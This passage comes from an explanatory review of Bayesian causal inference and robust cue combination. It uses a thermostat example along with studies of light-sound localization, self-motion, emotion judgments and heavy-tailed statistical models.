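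Astronomy provides an extreme example. Two telescopes record a point of light in slightly different places, and astronomers want to know whether it is one object. Budavári and Szalay (2007), in *Probabilistic Cross-Identification of Astronomical Sources*, answer this with the same kind of comparison. *Radio Continuum Surveys with Square Kilometre Array Pathfinders* (2012) gives the Bayes factor for two detections with small errors:

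B = 2/(σ₁² + σ₂²) × exp(−ψ² / (2(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

Here ψ is the angle between the detections, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their errors, all in radians. The exponential shrinks as ψ grows relative to the errors. The factor in front of it is very large when the errors are small, because two unrelated objects could be anywhere in the sky.

Suppose both errors are 1 arcsecond (1/3600 of a degree) and the detections are 5 arcseconds apart. Relative to the errors, this gap is about as large as the one in the 17/25 case, yet the Bayes factor is about 80 million in favour of a single object, compared with 0.008 for the thermostat. But if the catalogue lists 100 million objects, the prior odds that a detection matches any particular one are about 1 in 100 million, so the final odds are close to even. A discrepancy alone, even one measured in SDs, therefore does not settle whether two cues share a source.

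### Forced fusion is the case p_common = 1

If p_common is 1, the two-source term in Bayes' rule is zero. The posterior probability of a common source is then 1 for every pair of cues, and the model average reduces to the reliability-weighted average. Reliability weighting is therefore a special case of the causal inference model, as is segregation, where p_common is 0.

With the new prior, forced fusion gives 20.4, 19.9 and 18.8 degrees in the three cases. The last two are slightly higher than the 19.8 and 18.6 degrees from the flat prior, because the prior mean of 21 now has some weight.

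An assistant that starts out certain that the words and the dial share a source (a p_common of 1) stays certain however far apart they are. If p_common is even slightly below 1, the cues can make the assistant doubt that there is one source. In the 17/25 case, seeing the cues lowers the probability of a common source from 0.95 to 0.14, or from 0.99 to 0.45.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization*, measured the errors this certainty causes in a machine. Their system used microphones and a camera to find the direction of sounds, many of which came from outside the camera's view. They looked at sounds for which the camera had found at least one plausible object, such as a person for speech. Only a third of these sounds came from something in view.

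| Method | Error, all sounds | Error, source in view | Error, source out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphones only | 30.4° | 28.2° | 31.0° |
| Always combine with the nearest plausible object | 61.5° | 12.7° | 89.2° |
| Combine if less than 20° apart | 29.6° | 26.2° | 31.0° |
| Causal inference with model averaging | 29.5° | 25.4° | 31.2° |

Always combining the cues more than halved the error when the source was in view, but nearly tripled it when the source was elsewhere. Causal inference avoided almost all of that increase. In this setting, Lee and colleagues could measure the prior, p_common. They set it to 0.33, the share of such sounds in their training data that came from something in view.

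However, the benefit of causal inference was small. For visible sources, it reduced the microphones' error by less than 3 degrees, while always combining the cues reduced it by more than 15. Overall, causal inference was barely better than the simple 20-degree cut-off. On a stereo version of the recordings, a network trained on sound and video together had a lower overall error than causal inference (22.2 degrees against 24.2), although causal inference was more accurate for visible sources. The strongest result is therefore that assuming a common source is harmful when most cues don't have one.

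### Three ways to turn the probability into an answer

After assigning a probability of 0.64 to a common source, the assistant still has to choose an estimate. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* (Wozny, Beierholm and Shams, 2010) compares three rules for doing this. Model averaging mixes the two estimates. Model selection uses only the estimate from the more probable explanation. Probability matching picks one explanation at random, in proportion to its probability, and uses its estimate.

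| Case | Model averaging | Model selection | Probability matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/22 | 20.7 °C | 20.4 °C | 20.4 °C (82% of the time) or 21.7 °C (18%) |
| 19/23 | 20.8 °C | 19.9 °C | 19.9 °C (64%) or 22.4 °C (36%) |
| 17/25 | 23.6 °C | 23.8 °C | 18.8 °C (3%) or 23.8 °C (97%) |

The rules differ only in how an observer uses the same beliefs about the number of sources. Sun and colleagues stress that two observers can therefore make identical inferences and still behave differently.

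The best rule depends on the observer's goal. Model averaging minimizes expected squared error, which in the 19/23 case is 2.9, compared with 3.7 for selection and 4.3 for matching. Selection is best if the goal is to judge the number of sources correctly, and it keeps the estimate consistent with that judgment.

Selection can also make the estimate jump suddenly. As the gap passes 4.8 degrees, the estimate goes from 19.7 to 22.7 degrees, so a tiny change in the dial setting could move the assistant's answer by 3 degrees. Lee and colleagues chose averaging partly to avoid such jumps when two visible objects were almost equally likely to be the source of a sound.

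When the probabilities are fixed, probability matching is less accurate than always choosing the more likely option. Wozny and colleagues give the example of a light that is green 70% of the time and blue 30% of the time. Someone who always guesses green is right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses green on 70% of trials is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But they point out that matching may help in a changing environment, because an observer who sometimes tries the less likely explanation has a better chance of discovering a new pattern. Experiments have not found one rule that everyone follows.

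Whether an observer uses model averaging or model selection may matter less than whether they consider both a shared source and separate sources. In *Bayesian Cue Integration as a Developmental Outcome of Reward Mediated Learning*, Weisswange, Rothkopf and colleagues (2011) simulated observers who turned towards a sight and a sound and earned more reward the closer they came to a source. Observers using model averaging earned 47.9% of the maximum reward, and those using model selection earned 47.0%. Observers who always combined the cues earned 37.9%, and those who always relied on the more reliable cue earned 41.6%.

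### Posteriors with two peaks

The rules differ most when the assistant has two plausible answers that are far apart. Suppose the person says "18" and sets the dial to 24. The probability of a common source is 0.25. If there is one source, the temperature behind the actions is about 19.3 degrees, and if there are two, it is about 23.1. The posterior for that temperature is a mixture of two bell curves, one for each explanation, with peaks near 19.5 and 23.1 degrees and a dip between them.

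Two peaks appear only if the estimates are far apart compared with their SDs and both explanations remain reasonably probable. None of the three main cases meets both conditions. In the 20/22 and 19/23 cases, the two curves overlap so much that they merge into a single peak. In the 17/25 case, the curves are far enough apart, but the one-source curve has only 3% of the probability, so it barely shows in the other curve's tail.

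Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting Up for Failure*, trained an artificial neural network to reproduce these posteriors for sights and sounds, using the values of p_common and the SDs that Körding and colleagues had estimated from people. When the cues were well separated, the posterior for the sound's position typically had one peak at the sound and another between the sound and the sight. The network reproduced most of the posteriors closely, but tended to do slightly worse at moderate separations, where the two peaks were most distinct.

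The posterior describes the observer's uncertainty on one occasion, while a graph of answers collects single estimates from many occasions, so a two-peaked posterior need not produce two-peaked answers. In simulations by Wozny and colleagues, model averaging mostly produced answers with one peak, even though it combined both explanations each time. Selection and matching mostly produced two peaks, because each answer came from one explanation or the other. Körding and colleagues warn that researchers often mistakenly compare the posterior directly with people's answers.

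### Does model averaging just average again?

Averaging two conflicting cues can give an estimate that matches neither, which is the problem that first motivated causal inference. Model averaging seems to bring this problem back. Suppose p_common is 0.9 when the person says "18" and chooses 24. The probability of a common source is then 0.43, and the model average is 21.5 degrees, close to the lowest point between the peaks. The temperature behind the actions has about a 10% chance of being within half a degree of 21.5, compared with 20% for 19.3 and 13% for 23.1.

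Model averaging partly answers this objection because, unlike forced fusion, it stops blending the cues once the conflict is large enough. In the 17/25 case it gives 23.6 degrees, almost the same as ignoring the words, while forced fusion gives 18.8. But this doesn't help at intermediate gaps, where the assistant is unsure which of two answers is right.

There, the justification depends on the cost of errors. If the cost is the squared error, the expected cost of any answer x is

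expected cost = variance of the posterior + (x − mean of the posterior)²

Only the second part depends on x, and it is zero when x is the mean. The mean is therefore the best answer for any shape of posterior, even when the mean falls in a dip. With a p_common of 0.9 in the 18/24 example, the expected squared error is 5.3 for an answer of 21.5 degrees, 7.9 for 23.1 and 9.8 for 19.3. The compromise of 21.5 degrees is rarely exactly right, but its worst errors are smaller than those of the other two answers.

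This is a reasonable way to weigh errors in room temperature. Most people hardly notice an error of half a degree, and each further degree bothers them more than the last. So an assistant that has to choose one temperature without knowing which explanation is true should prefer a setting that is slightly wrong to one that risks being very wrong.

Squared error is not always appropriate, though. *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* notes that models of movement often use it because it simplifies the mathematics, but that it tends to penalise large errors too heavily. If the cost were the absolute size of the error, the best answer would be the posterior median, which is 21.2 degrees in this example, so the assistant would still compromise.

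The compromise fails when being close has no value. If only an answer within half a degree counts as correct, the assistant should choose a temperature near 19.4, even though it will usually be wrong. The compromise also fails when no meaningful option lies between the two answers, as when someone asks for tea and then reaches for the coffee.

The assistant should also depart from the mean if errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. For example, if a room that is too cold would be dangerous for a frail person, the best setting is above the mean.

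Squared error can also mislead a system during training. In a separate colour-memory task, Radmard and colleagues used it to train a network on answers that clustered around two colours. The network learned the mean of the clusters instead of learning that there were two, so it gave colours in between, which were rare in the training answers.

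## What experiments show people do

If people always fuse the cues, a light should shift the apparent position of a sound by the same share of the distance between them, however far apart they are. That share should shrink as the distance grows if people infer the number of sources.

### Locating a light and a sound

Körding and colleagues tested these predictions on 20 students. On each trial, the students saw a striped patch on a screen for 35 milliseconds, heard a burst of noise through headphones, or got both at once. The patch and the noise each independently took one of five positions, from 10 degrees left of centre to 10 degrees right. The students pressed one key to report where they had seen the patch and another to report where they had heard the noise, and they got no feedback. The researchers excluded one student who could barely locate the sounds.

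The students often reported two different positions, whereas an observer who always fuses the cues would report the same position twice. The reported position of the noise still shifted towards the patch, but the shift was a smaller share of the distance between them when they were farther apart.

The model has four adjustable values: the SDs of the visual and auditory errors, the SD of the prior over positions, and p_common. It explained 97% of the variation (R² = 0.97) in 250 response frequencies, which record how often the students pressed each key for each pairing of patch and noise. When the researchers fitted the model to half of the data, it explained 96% of the variation in the other half, so the close fit was not due to overfitting.

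Forced fusion's R² of 0.56 describes only how the bias changed with distance, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.97, which describes all the key presses. For a fairer comparison, Körding and colleagues fitted each model to each student's answers and calculated how probable those answers were under that model.

| Model | Average log-likelihood, relative to the best model |
|---|---|
| Causal inference with model averaging | 0 |
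| Causal inference, choosing the position most likely to be exactly right | −11 |
| Segregation (p_common = 0) | −25 |
| Forced fusion (p_common = 1) | −311 |

These are natural logarithms, so a difference of 11 means the answers were about 60,000 times as probable under the better model. Two alternative models, which link the two positions through a different prior, scored −18 and −22.

Forced fusion did so badly because the students saw much more precisely than they heard. The fitted standard deviations of their errors were 2.1 degrees for sight and 9.2 degrees for sound, so a student who always fused the cues would have given sight more than 90% of the weight and placed nearly every noise very close to the patch.

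Segregation came much closer because the fitted p_common was only 0.28. With these average values, the calculated probability of a common source is just 0.39 even when the patch and the noise both seem to be straight ahead. The students therefore mostly kept the two cues apart and let the patch influence their answers a little. This was sensible, because if all 25 pairings were equally frequent, the patch and the noise were in the same place on only a fifth of the trials.

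### Why people seem to hear a sound move away from a light

People who infer the number of sources should also be able to report it. Körding and colleagues checked this against an earlier experiment, in which people pointed at the source of a sound and said whether the sound and a light had one cause or two. Participants reported a single cause less often when the sound and light were farther apart, and a model that infers the number of causes explained 72% of the variation in these reports.

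When pointing to the sound, people who reported one cause pointed close to the light, as expected, but those who reported two causes pointed past the sound, on the side away from the light. Earlier models of cue combination could not explain this effect, called negative bias. The causal inference model reproduces it and explains 87% of the variation in bias, although the model has no mechanism that pushes the estimates apart.

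The way the researchers sorted the trials explains this. Suppose the light is 5 degrees to the right and the sound is straight ahead. Hearing is imprecise, so the sound seems to come from a different place each time, with an SD of 7.6 degrees in this experiment. Suppose also that a listener reports two causes whenever the sound seems more than 10 degrees from the light (a cut-off invented for illustration).

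Most of the two-cause reports then come from trials on which the sound happened to seem far to the left. The sound seems to be about 7 degrees left of centre on average on two-cause trials and about 3 degrees right of centre on one-cause trials. The average over all trials is zero, so the light has had no effect on what the listener hears. The negative bias appears because the same error that shifts the sound's apparent position also affects whether the listener reports one cause or two.

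The thermostat assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose a person always wants 21 degrees, and their words and settings have the usual error SDs of 1 and 2 degrees. Errors alone will push the two cues more than 4.8 degrees apart about 3% of the time, with an average gap of 5.6 degrees in those cases. An assistant that reviewed only these apparent conflicts would wrongly conclude that the person's actions regularly contradict their words.

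### Do people take reliability into account?

People might not calculate any probabilities when they stop combining cues that are far apart. They could follow a simple rule, or heuristic, of combining cues only if they are closer than some fixed distance.

An optimal observer also has a cut-off, but it depends on how reliable the cues are. Halving both error standard deviations in the thermostat example lowers the cut-off from 4.8 degrees to 2.5, and doubling them raises it to 10.4.

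A fixed cut-off works well while reliability stays the same but can fail badly when it changes. Suppose the assistant always uses a cut-off of 4.8 degrees and meets someone whose error SDs are half the usual size. This person says "19" and sets the dial to 23. Because the 4-degree gap is below the cut-off, the assistant combines the cues and estimates that the temperature behind the setting is 19.8 degrees. An optimal observer would give a common source a probability of only 0.03 and estimate 22.7 degrees.

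An experiment has to vary the reliability of the cues to tell averaging apart from inferring separate sources. Acerbi, Dokka and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, did this by showing 11 people visual motion at three levels of clarity. The participants judged the direction of their own movement from the motion they saw and the motion they felt through their sense of balance. The two directions matched on 20% of trials and differed by 5 to 40 degrees on the rest.

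In one task, participants judged the source explicitly by saying whether the two directions were the same or different. In another, they said whether the movement they felt was to the left or right of straight ahead. This second task tests causal inference implicitly, because participants have to decide how much to trust the visual motion without being asked about it.

Blurring the visual motion makes its apparent direction vary more, so a person's answers change even if their cut-off does not. A change in answers is therefore not enough to identify the person's strategy. Acerbi and colleagues fitted models of each strategy and calculated the probability that each was the most common among participants, with an allowance for chance.

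| Strategy | Same or different | Left or right | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal causal inference | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Fixed cut-off | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| No causal inference | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

In the last column, "no causal inference" means that people fused the cues in the left-or-right task, whatever they did in the other one.

The explicit judgments favoured optimal inference, and the left-or-right judgments did not distinguish between the strategies. But when one set of values had to explain all of a participant's answers, including those from single-cue trials, the fixed cut-off fitted best. The cut-off averaged about 26 degrees.

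Acerbi and colleagues describe this evidence as positive but not decisive. They suspect that people follow an imperfect rule that happened to resemble a fixed cut-off at the levels of clarity tested. Their finding also concerns only the decision whether to combine the cues, so people who ignore reliability when making that decision may still use it to weight the cues they combine.

The fitted p_common was 0.56, although the directions matched on only 20% of trials. That is twice the value from the experiment with patches and noises, where the true rate was probably about the same. A plausible reason is that the motion people see and the motion they feel nearly always have the same source outside the laboratory. Acerbi and colleagues point out that researchers can measure the size of a person's errors independently of the model, but nobody has found a way to do this for the tendency to assume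 a common source.

Conclusions about people's strategies also depend on what a model assumes about errors and priors. Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) examined these assumptions in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*. Fifteen people each completed 3,000 trials in which they located lights and sounds or judged whether they came from the same place. The usual model, which assumes a constant standard deviation for errors and a normal prior, fitted poorly. Errors were smallest straight ahead, grew towards the sides and then levelled off. The prior had a sharp peak straight ahead and broad tails.

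Correcting these assumptions improved the fit far more than changing the strategy did. Probability matching was the best-fitting strategy, model averaging was close behind, and model selection was consistently last. Liu and colleagues did not test fixed cut-offs, so their results don't settle whether people use reliability when deciding whether to combine cues.

In one study, people's errors were larger when two cues arrived together than when each came alone, by a factor of about 1.6 for sounds and 1.1 for lights. The classic tests of averaging assume that these errors are the same size in both cases. If they grow when cues arrive together, predictions based on single cues will overstate how much people should gain from having both, which could explain some of the shortfalls that earlier researchers found.

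People may also differ in strategy. Chan, Stiles and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot*, used an illusion in which two flashes accompanied by three beeps look like three flashes. No single strategy was the best fit for most of their 20 participants. When the flashes crossed the eye's blind spot, the fitted visual errors grew, but p_common, the expectation of a common source, stayed about the same. This fits the model's assumption that this expectation is separate from the reliability of a cue.

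### When a speaker addresses the listener

Besides the gap between two cues, signs that someone intends to communicate can also be evidence that the cues belong together. A waiter who turns to a guest, looks at them and speaks is performing a single act, but he may not be if he coughs while looking away. *Prior expectations guide multisensory integration during face-to-face communication* reports two experiments, with 34 participants each, on whether people are more likely to combine a voice and a body when both signal an intention to communicate.

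Participants watched videos of a woman who appeared on the left, in the centre or on the right of a screen. Her voice came through headphones from one of the same three positions, up to 18 degrees from her image. In the communicative condition, she raised her head, looked at the viewer and said an Italian word. In the other condition, she kept her head down and made a meaningless "a" sound. After each clip, participants reported the position of either the voice or the woman.

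The researchers made the communicative clips feel like conversation by telling participants that the woman was speaking to them over a live connection and asking them to guess the theme that linked her words, such as "summer" for "sun", "holidays" and "beach".

In the first experiment, the fitted p_common was 0.08 higher in the communicative condition, but the woman's image shifted the perceived location of the voice no more than in the non-communicative condition. A design flaw appears to explain this. The clips of meaningless sounds lasted half a second, while the communicative clips lasted about a second and a half, and short sounds are harder to locate. Participants therefore relied more on the image in the non-communicative condition, which hid the effect of the lower p_common.

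In the second experiment, all the clips had about the same length. The fitted p_common was 0.11 higher in the communicative condition, and this time the image did pull the voice's perceived position more strongly. The difference in pull was small, 0.06 on a scale where 0 means relying only on the voice's position and 1 means relying only on the image's.

In both experiments, causal inference explained people's answers far better than forced fusion, but a model with a fixed cut-off fit better than the optimal causal inference model. These last two models made almost identical predictions, and each explained about 95% of the variation. People whose fitted p_common rose most in the communicative condition also tended to have the largest increase in their fitted cut-off, so the two models probably describe the same tendency in different terms.

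The heuristic's better fit is weaker evidence than it seems that people ignore reliability. The researchers did not vary the clarity of the video, and they fitted a separate cut-off for each condition, so they did not test the fixed rule under changing reliability. The fixed cut-off also either combines the cues or separates them, while the optimal model in this comparison always used model averaging, which blends the two answers. People may have switched between the two answers and still taken reliability into account.

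The higher p_common may not be due to the intention to communicate, because the communicative clips also had real words, more movement and a task that demanded attention. The researchers suggest comparing these clips with videos in which the speaker moves but looks away and talks in a language the listener doesn't know.

### Judging emotions from faces and situations

In the experiments described so far, people judged positions and directions. To judge an emotion, they have to infer something about another person's mind. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, propose that people do this with an informal theory in which events cause emotions, depending on what the person believes and wants, and emotions cause facial expressions and actions. An observer can therefore infer an emotion both from the event that caused it and from the facial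 expression it produced.

If the same emotion links the situation and the face, the two cues combine like this:

P(e | c, f) ∝ P(e | c) × P(e | f) / P(e)

Here e is the emotion, c is the situation (the context) and f is the face. The formula divides by the prior, P(e), because P(e | c) and P(e | f) both include it, so just multiplying them would count it twice.

For example, suppose someone smiles after losing their wallet, and the only options are happy and sad, with equal priors. If the probability of happiness is 0.8 given the smile alone and 0.1 given the loss alone, the formula gives 0.31 for the two together. The smile raises the probability of happiness, but sadness remains more likely.

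In *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* (2024), Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether people's judgments follow this formula. They used 604 written scenes, each paired with a photograph of an actor performing it. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a driver backs into his motorcycle. Three groups, each with more than 800 people, rated 13 emotions from the scene alone, the face alone or both. The researchers then compared three predictions with the ratings from the group that had both cues.

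| Prediction based on | Correlation with ratings from both cues | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 0.865 | 0.042 |
| Situation and face combined | 0.840 | 0.071 |
| Face only | 0.660 | 0.075 |

Predictions based on the situation alone correlated slightly better with the ratings than predictions based on the combination, and had much smaller errors. Part of this difference may come from the rating scale. The researchers had turned ratings of how intense each emotion seemed into probabilities. When they used ratings of certainty instead, the two predictions fitted about equally well.

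The combined prediction did worse than the prediction from the situation alone, so the formula seems to have given the faces more influence than people did. Uninformative faces wouldn't explain this result, because if a face carried no information, P(e | f) would equal the prior and the two predictions would be the same. One possible reason for the mismatch, which Goel and colleagues discuss, is that the formula assumes the situation affects the face only through the emotion. People may instead expect anger at a boss to look different from anger at a driver who cuts them off. If so, a face can't be interpreted separately from the situation, and multiplying the two probabilities is wrong.

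Combining the cues gave the better prediction for amusement and happiness. The situation alone was better for awe, embarrassment, fear, interest, pride and shame, and there was no clear difference for the other five emotions. Goel and colleagues suggest that people use faces more for emotions whose expressions they often see, such as happiness.

People also differed in which cues they relied on. In the largest sample, the situation alone best predicted the judgments of 77% of participants, the face alone was best for 4%, and the two combined were best for 20%. In another sample, the figures were 59%, 18% and 23%. When participants repeated the task two weeks later, their reliance on the situation and their tendency to combine cues were moderately stable.

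Goel and colleagues criticise many earlier studies for setting faces against situations, for instance by pairing a frightened face with a situation that would make most people angry. Researchers often picked exaggerated, unambiguous examples of each, so participants may have assumed that only one cue could be right and ignored the other. If so, one cue seemed dominant because of how the experiment was designed.

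This criticism matters for any study of conflicting evidence, because testing the causal inference model requires a strong conflict. The model also predicts that people will stop combining cues that clash badly. When someone ignores the face in such a study, they may have inferred that it has a separate source, or they may only be trying to give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Asking participants whether the face was a reaction to the situation would help separate these explanations.

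Goel and colleagues avoided artificial conflicts by using faces that actors had posed for those particular scenes, so every face belonged with its situation. Their study tests whether people combine related cues, not what they do when a face has a different cause, such as a memory or a wish to appear calm. None of their three predictions allowed for separate sources.

### From positions and emotions to goals

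None of these experiments asked people to infer a goal from conflicting words and actions. The closest link is the informal theory that Ong and colleagues describe, in which actions, like facial expressions, are effects of a hidden mental state. They include judgments from an action and an expression together among the inferences people can make, even when the two conflict. Although this doesn't test how people infer goals, it gives a reason to expect similar reasoning.

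People give a conflicting cue less influence as the conflict grows, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to words and actions. It holds for sights, sounds and self-motion, and for the voice and image of a speaker. People may also expect words and actions to agree more when someone addresses them directly, but the evidence comes from experiments in which people judged where a voice came from, not what the speaker wanted.

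The fitted numbers can't be transferred to words and actions. In two experiments where the cues matched about equally often, p_common was 0.28 for patches and noises and 0.56 for self-motion. There is no reason to think either value describes how strongly people expect someone's words to match their actions.

Goals also differ from positions in ways that could change how people reason. Two goals often have no meaningful midpoint, and a gap between someone's words and their goal isn't necessarily a random error. A guest who says "I'd love to stay" while putting on a coat may just be polite.

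Judgments about goals are also harder to verify. In the experiments with lights and sounds, the researchers knew where each cue came from, so they could measure how people combined the cues and how accurate their judgments were. Goel and colleagues compared people's judgments with predictions built from other people's ratings. An observer could match those predictions perfectly and still be wrong about what a person feels if most of the raters were wrong too.

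## Other models that limit the pull of a conflicting cue

A conflicting cue can lose influence even in a model that allows only one source. Reliability-weighted averaging gives a cue the same weight however much it conflicts with the others, because it assumes normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large. An observer who expects an occasional very large error can still assume a single source and treat the conflicting cue as one of those errors.

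### Why normal errors always produce a compromise

*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of statistical work on this idea. It describes two sources of information, such as a prior and an observation, as conflicting when they suggest quite different values. Models built on normal distributions typically put the posterior between the two, where it may agree with neither. In the 17/25 case, averaging with a flat prior gives 18.6 degrees, which is 1.6 SDs from the words and 3.2 SDs from the dial setting.

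The compromise arises because the logarithm of a normal likelihood falls with the square of the error, so each further degree of error lowers it by more than the last. A setting twice as far from the estimate therefore pulls on it twice as hard.

Under a heavy-tailed distribution, large errors are more common than under a normal one, and the pull of a conflicting cue eventually weakens as the conflict grows. The standard example is Student's t, a bell curve whose tails get heavier as a number called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. With very many degrees of freedom, the curve is practically normal. If the dial's error follows a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2 degrees, it exceeds 8 degrees about once in 36 settings. A normal error with an SD of 2 degrees exceeds 8 degrees about once in 16,000 settings.

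Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, work out when a source of information stops influencing the posterior completely. They consider distributions whose tails fall roughly in proportion to 1/x^ρ, where x is distance, and call the exponent ρ the credence of that source. A t distribution has a credence of one more than its degrees of freedom. A normal distribution has infinite credence because its tails fall faster than any power of x. Credence determines which source prevails when sources are far apart, while variance determines how much weight each gets when they agree.

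Their result for a quantity like the preferred temperature concerns an observation that moves further and further from everything else the observer knows. If the observation's error has credence ρ, the posterior approaches what it would have been without the observation, provided that the error density is continuous and falls away smoothly in the tails, and that the remaining information has normal-type tails or a credence above ρ + 1. In the thermostat example, the words supply the remaining information. Normal errors on the words and t errors on the dial meet these conditions, so the influence of the dial setting approaches zero as it moves further from the words. If both cues have normal errors, the posterior remains a compromise at any distance.

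### The thermostat with a heavy-tailed dial

Suppose the prior is flat, the words have a normal error with an SD of 1, and the dial has the t error just described. Write d for the gap between the cues, and x for how far the most probable temperature lies from the words in the direction of the setting. At the peak of the posterior, the pulls of the two cues balance:

x = 4(d − x) / (12 + (d − x)²)

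The left side is the pull of the words, and the right side is the pull of the setting. On the right, 4 is the degrees of freedom plus one, and 12 is the degrees of freedom times the squared scale. The setting's pull grows with its distance from the estimate up to √12, or about 3.5 degrees, and then shrinks.

The next table compares this with normal and double-exponential errors, both with an SD of 2 degrees. Under a double-exponential distribution, each further degree of error lowers the logarithm of the likelihood by the same amount.

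| Case | Shift from the words, normal errors | Double-exponential errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/22 | 0.40 degrees | 0.71 degrees | 0.43 degrees |
| 19/23 | 0.80 degrees | 0.71 degrees | 0.58 degrees |
| 17/25 | 1.60 degrees | 0.71 degrees | 0.44 degrees |

With t errors, the most probable temperatures are 20.4, 19.6 and 17.4 degrees. The shift is largest at a gap of about 4 degrees, which is also where the words had the most influence in the two-source model. Double-exponential errors limit the pull but never remove it, as Andrade and O'Hagan also note.

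Lower reliability alone does not explain why the dial loses influence. The t distribution has an SD of about 3.5 degrees because of its tails, but a normal error with that SD would give the dial a weight of 0.08 at every gap. The shifts would be 0.15, 0.31 and 0.62 degrees, still growing in proportion to the gap.

The conflicting cue is completely rejected only in the limit, as the gap grows without bound, and thermostat settings never differ by that much. At a gap of 8 degrees, the dial still moves the estimate as far as it does at a gap of 2. Even at a gap of 20 degrees, the shift would be about 0.2 degrees. Unlike under forced fusion, the assistant becomes less certain as the conflict grows. The SD of its posterior rises from 0.92 degrees in the 20/22 case to 0.99 and then 1.02, close to the SD of 1 it would have from the words alone.

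### The tails decide which cue loses

The cues themselves gave the assistant no reason to doubt the dial. The results change if the words have a t-distributed error with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, and the dial has a normal error with an SD of 2.

| Case | Heavy tail on the dial | Heavy tail on the words |
|---|---|---|
| 20/22 | 20.4 °C | 20.3 °C |
| 19/23 | 19.6 °C | 19.7 °C |
| 17/25 | 17.4 °C | 22.3 °C |

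The choice hardly matters in the first two cases, but it changes the answer by almost 5 degrees in the third, even though the words are still the more precise cue, judging by the scales. Data from ordinary days, when words and settings roughly agree, would do little to show which assumption is right.

If both cues have t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, neither has higher credence, so the model doesn't reject either one. As the gap between them becomes very large, the posterior splits into two peaks, with about eight ninths of the probability near the words and one ninth near the setting. The words get the larger share because their scale is smaller.

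The assistant therefore needs a reason to expect wild errors from one cue in particular. It might expect them from the dial, because Kempton's interviews showed that people with the valve theory sometimes turn it far above the temperature they want. A guest's words could also be far off, since a polite guest may name whatever temperature the host seems to prefer.

Additional cues can also resolve the conflict. Andrade and O'Hagan show that the credences of independent observations add up when the observations agree. If all the observations have the same heavy-tailed error and the prior is uninformative, the posterior eventually rejects the smaller group. With only two cues there is no majority, so the result depends entirely on the assumptions about the tails.

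### Inferring reliability from the conflict

Heavy tails also arise when the assistant doesn't know how reliable a cue is. Suppose every setting has a normal error, but the person is careful on some days and careless on others, so the SD varies. The distribution of errors, averaged over the possible SDs, has heavier tails than any single normal distribution. If the reliability follows a gamma distribution (a standard choice for positive quantities), the errors follow exactly a Student's t distribution.

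A large gap then suggests that this was a careless day. In the three cases, the t error has the same effect on the most probable temperature as a normal error with an SD of 1.9, 2.4 and 4.2 degrees, respectively. The assistant still weights by reliability, but it estimates that reliability partly from the conflict.

The inference is easier to follow with only two kinds of day. Suppose the dial's error has an SD of 2 degrees on 90% of days and 8 degrees on the other 10%, the careless days. After comparing the cues, the assistant puts the probability of a careless day at 0.04, 0.12 and 0.92 in the three cases. The setting shifts its mean estimate away from the words by 0.38, 0.71 and 0.24 degrees. These calculations closely resemble those of the two-source model, but here both cues refer to one preference, and the assistant is inferring how large the dial's error was.

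This only works because the assistant doubts one cue more than the other. If it instead suspected a general problem that had multiplied both error SDs by the same unknown factor, it would become less certain without reducing the pull of either cue. In the 17/25 case, the gap is 3.6 times what it would expect by chance, so it might multiply both SDs by 3.6. The weights would remain 0.8 and 0.2 and the estimate would remain 18.6 degrees, but the estimate's SD would rise from 0.89 to 3.2.

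An assistant could instead learn the size of a person's errors from many past occasions. One bizarre setting would then distort what it learns, even with heavy tails. Andrade and O'Hagan prove that an outlier is only partly rejected when the unknown quantity is the spread of the errors. In their example, the observations 1, 2, 2 and 4 give an expected spread of 2.69. As a fifth observation moves further away, the estimated spread grows without limit if the errors are normal, but levels off at 4.76, still well above 2.69, if they follow a t distribution.

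Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, finds a similar trace when the conflicting information is a prior belief about a regression coefficient, which measures how strongly one variable is related to another. A Student-t prior centred in the wrong place still affects the estimated spread of the errors, though only slightly in large samples. Priors with even heavier tails remove this effect, but they fail when the prior is far too narrow. Gagnon needs tails that stop falling altogether to solve that problem. Heavy tails are therefore a weaker safeguard when someone has greatly overestimated how precise their information is.

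### When an assumption about the cue fails

Knill, in *Robust cue integration*, derives heavy tails from what an observer knows about the world, whereas statisticians often choose them for convenience. The example is again the ellipse that people see as a tilted circle, so that its outline serves as a cue to slant. Most figures with such an outline really are circles, but some are ellipses. The likelihood of a given slant is therefore a mixture of a narrow part for circles and a broad part for ellipses of random shape, and the broad part gives the mixture its heavy tails.

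Knill combined this cue with the slight difference between the two eyes' images, which indicates slant without any assumption about the figure's shape. In a model where 90% of figures are circles, the outline has substantial weight while the two cues roughly agree. As the conflict grows, an elliptical figure becomes a better explanation of the outline than a circle, and the outline's weight falls smoothly to the level justified for random ellipses.

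People behaved this way in two experiments, giving the outline less weight as the conflict grew but never ignoring it completely. In the model, the outline of a random ellipse still gives some information about slant, because even random ellipses tend to be fairly round. The dial's weight in the two-day thermostat also never reaches zero. It falls from 0.2 to about 0.015 on a day that is certainly careless, and no gap, however large, can lower it further.

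Both cues come from the same surface, but the assumption that linked the outline to the slant has failed. Once the observer knows the slant from the other cue, they can even use the outline to work out the figure's true shape. In the same way, an assistant that already knew Bill's preferred temperature could use his settings on cold evenings to learn the rule he follows.

### Priors that make two values likely to match

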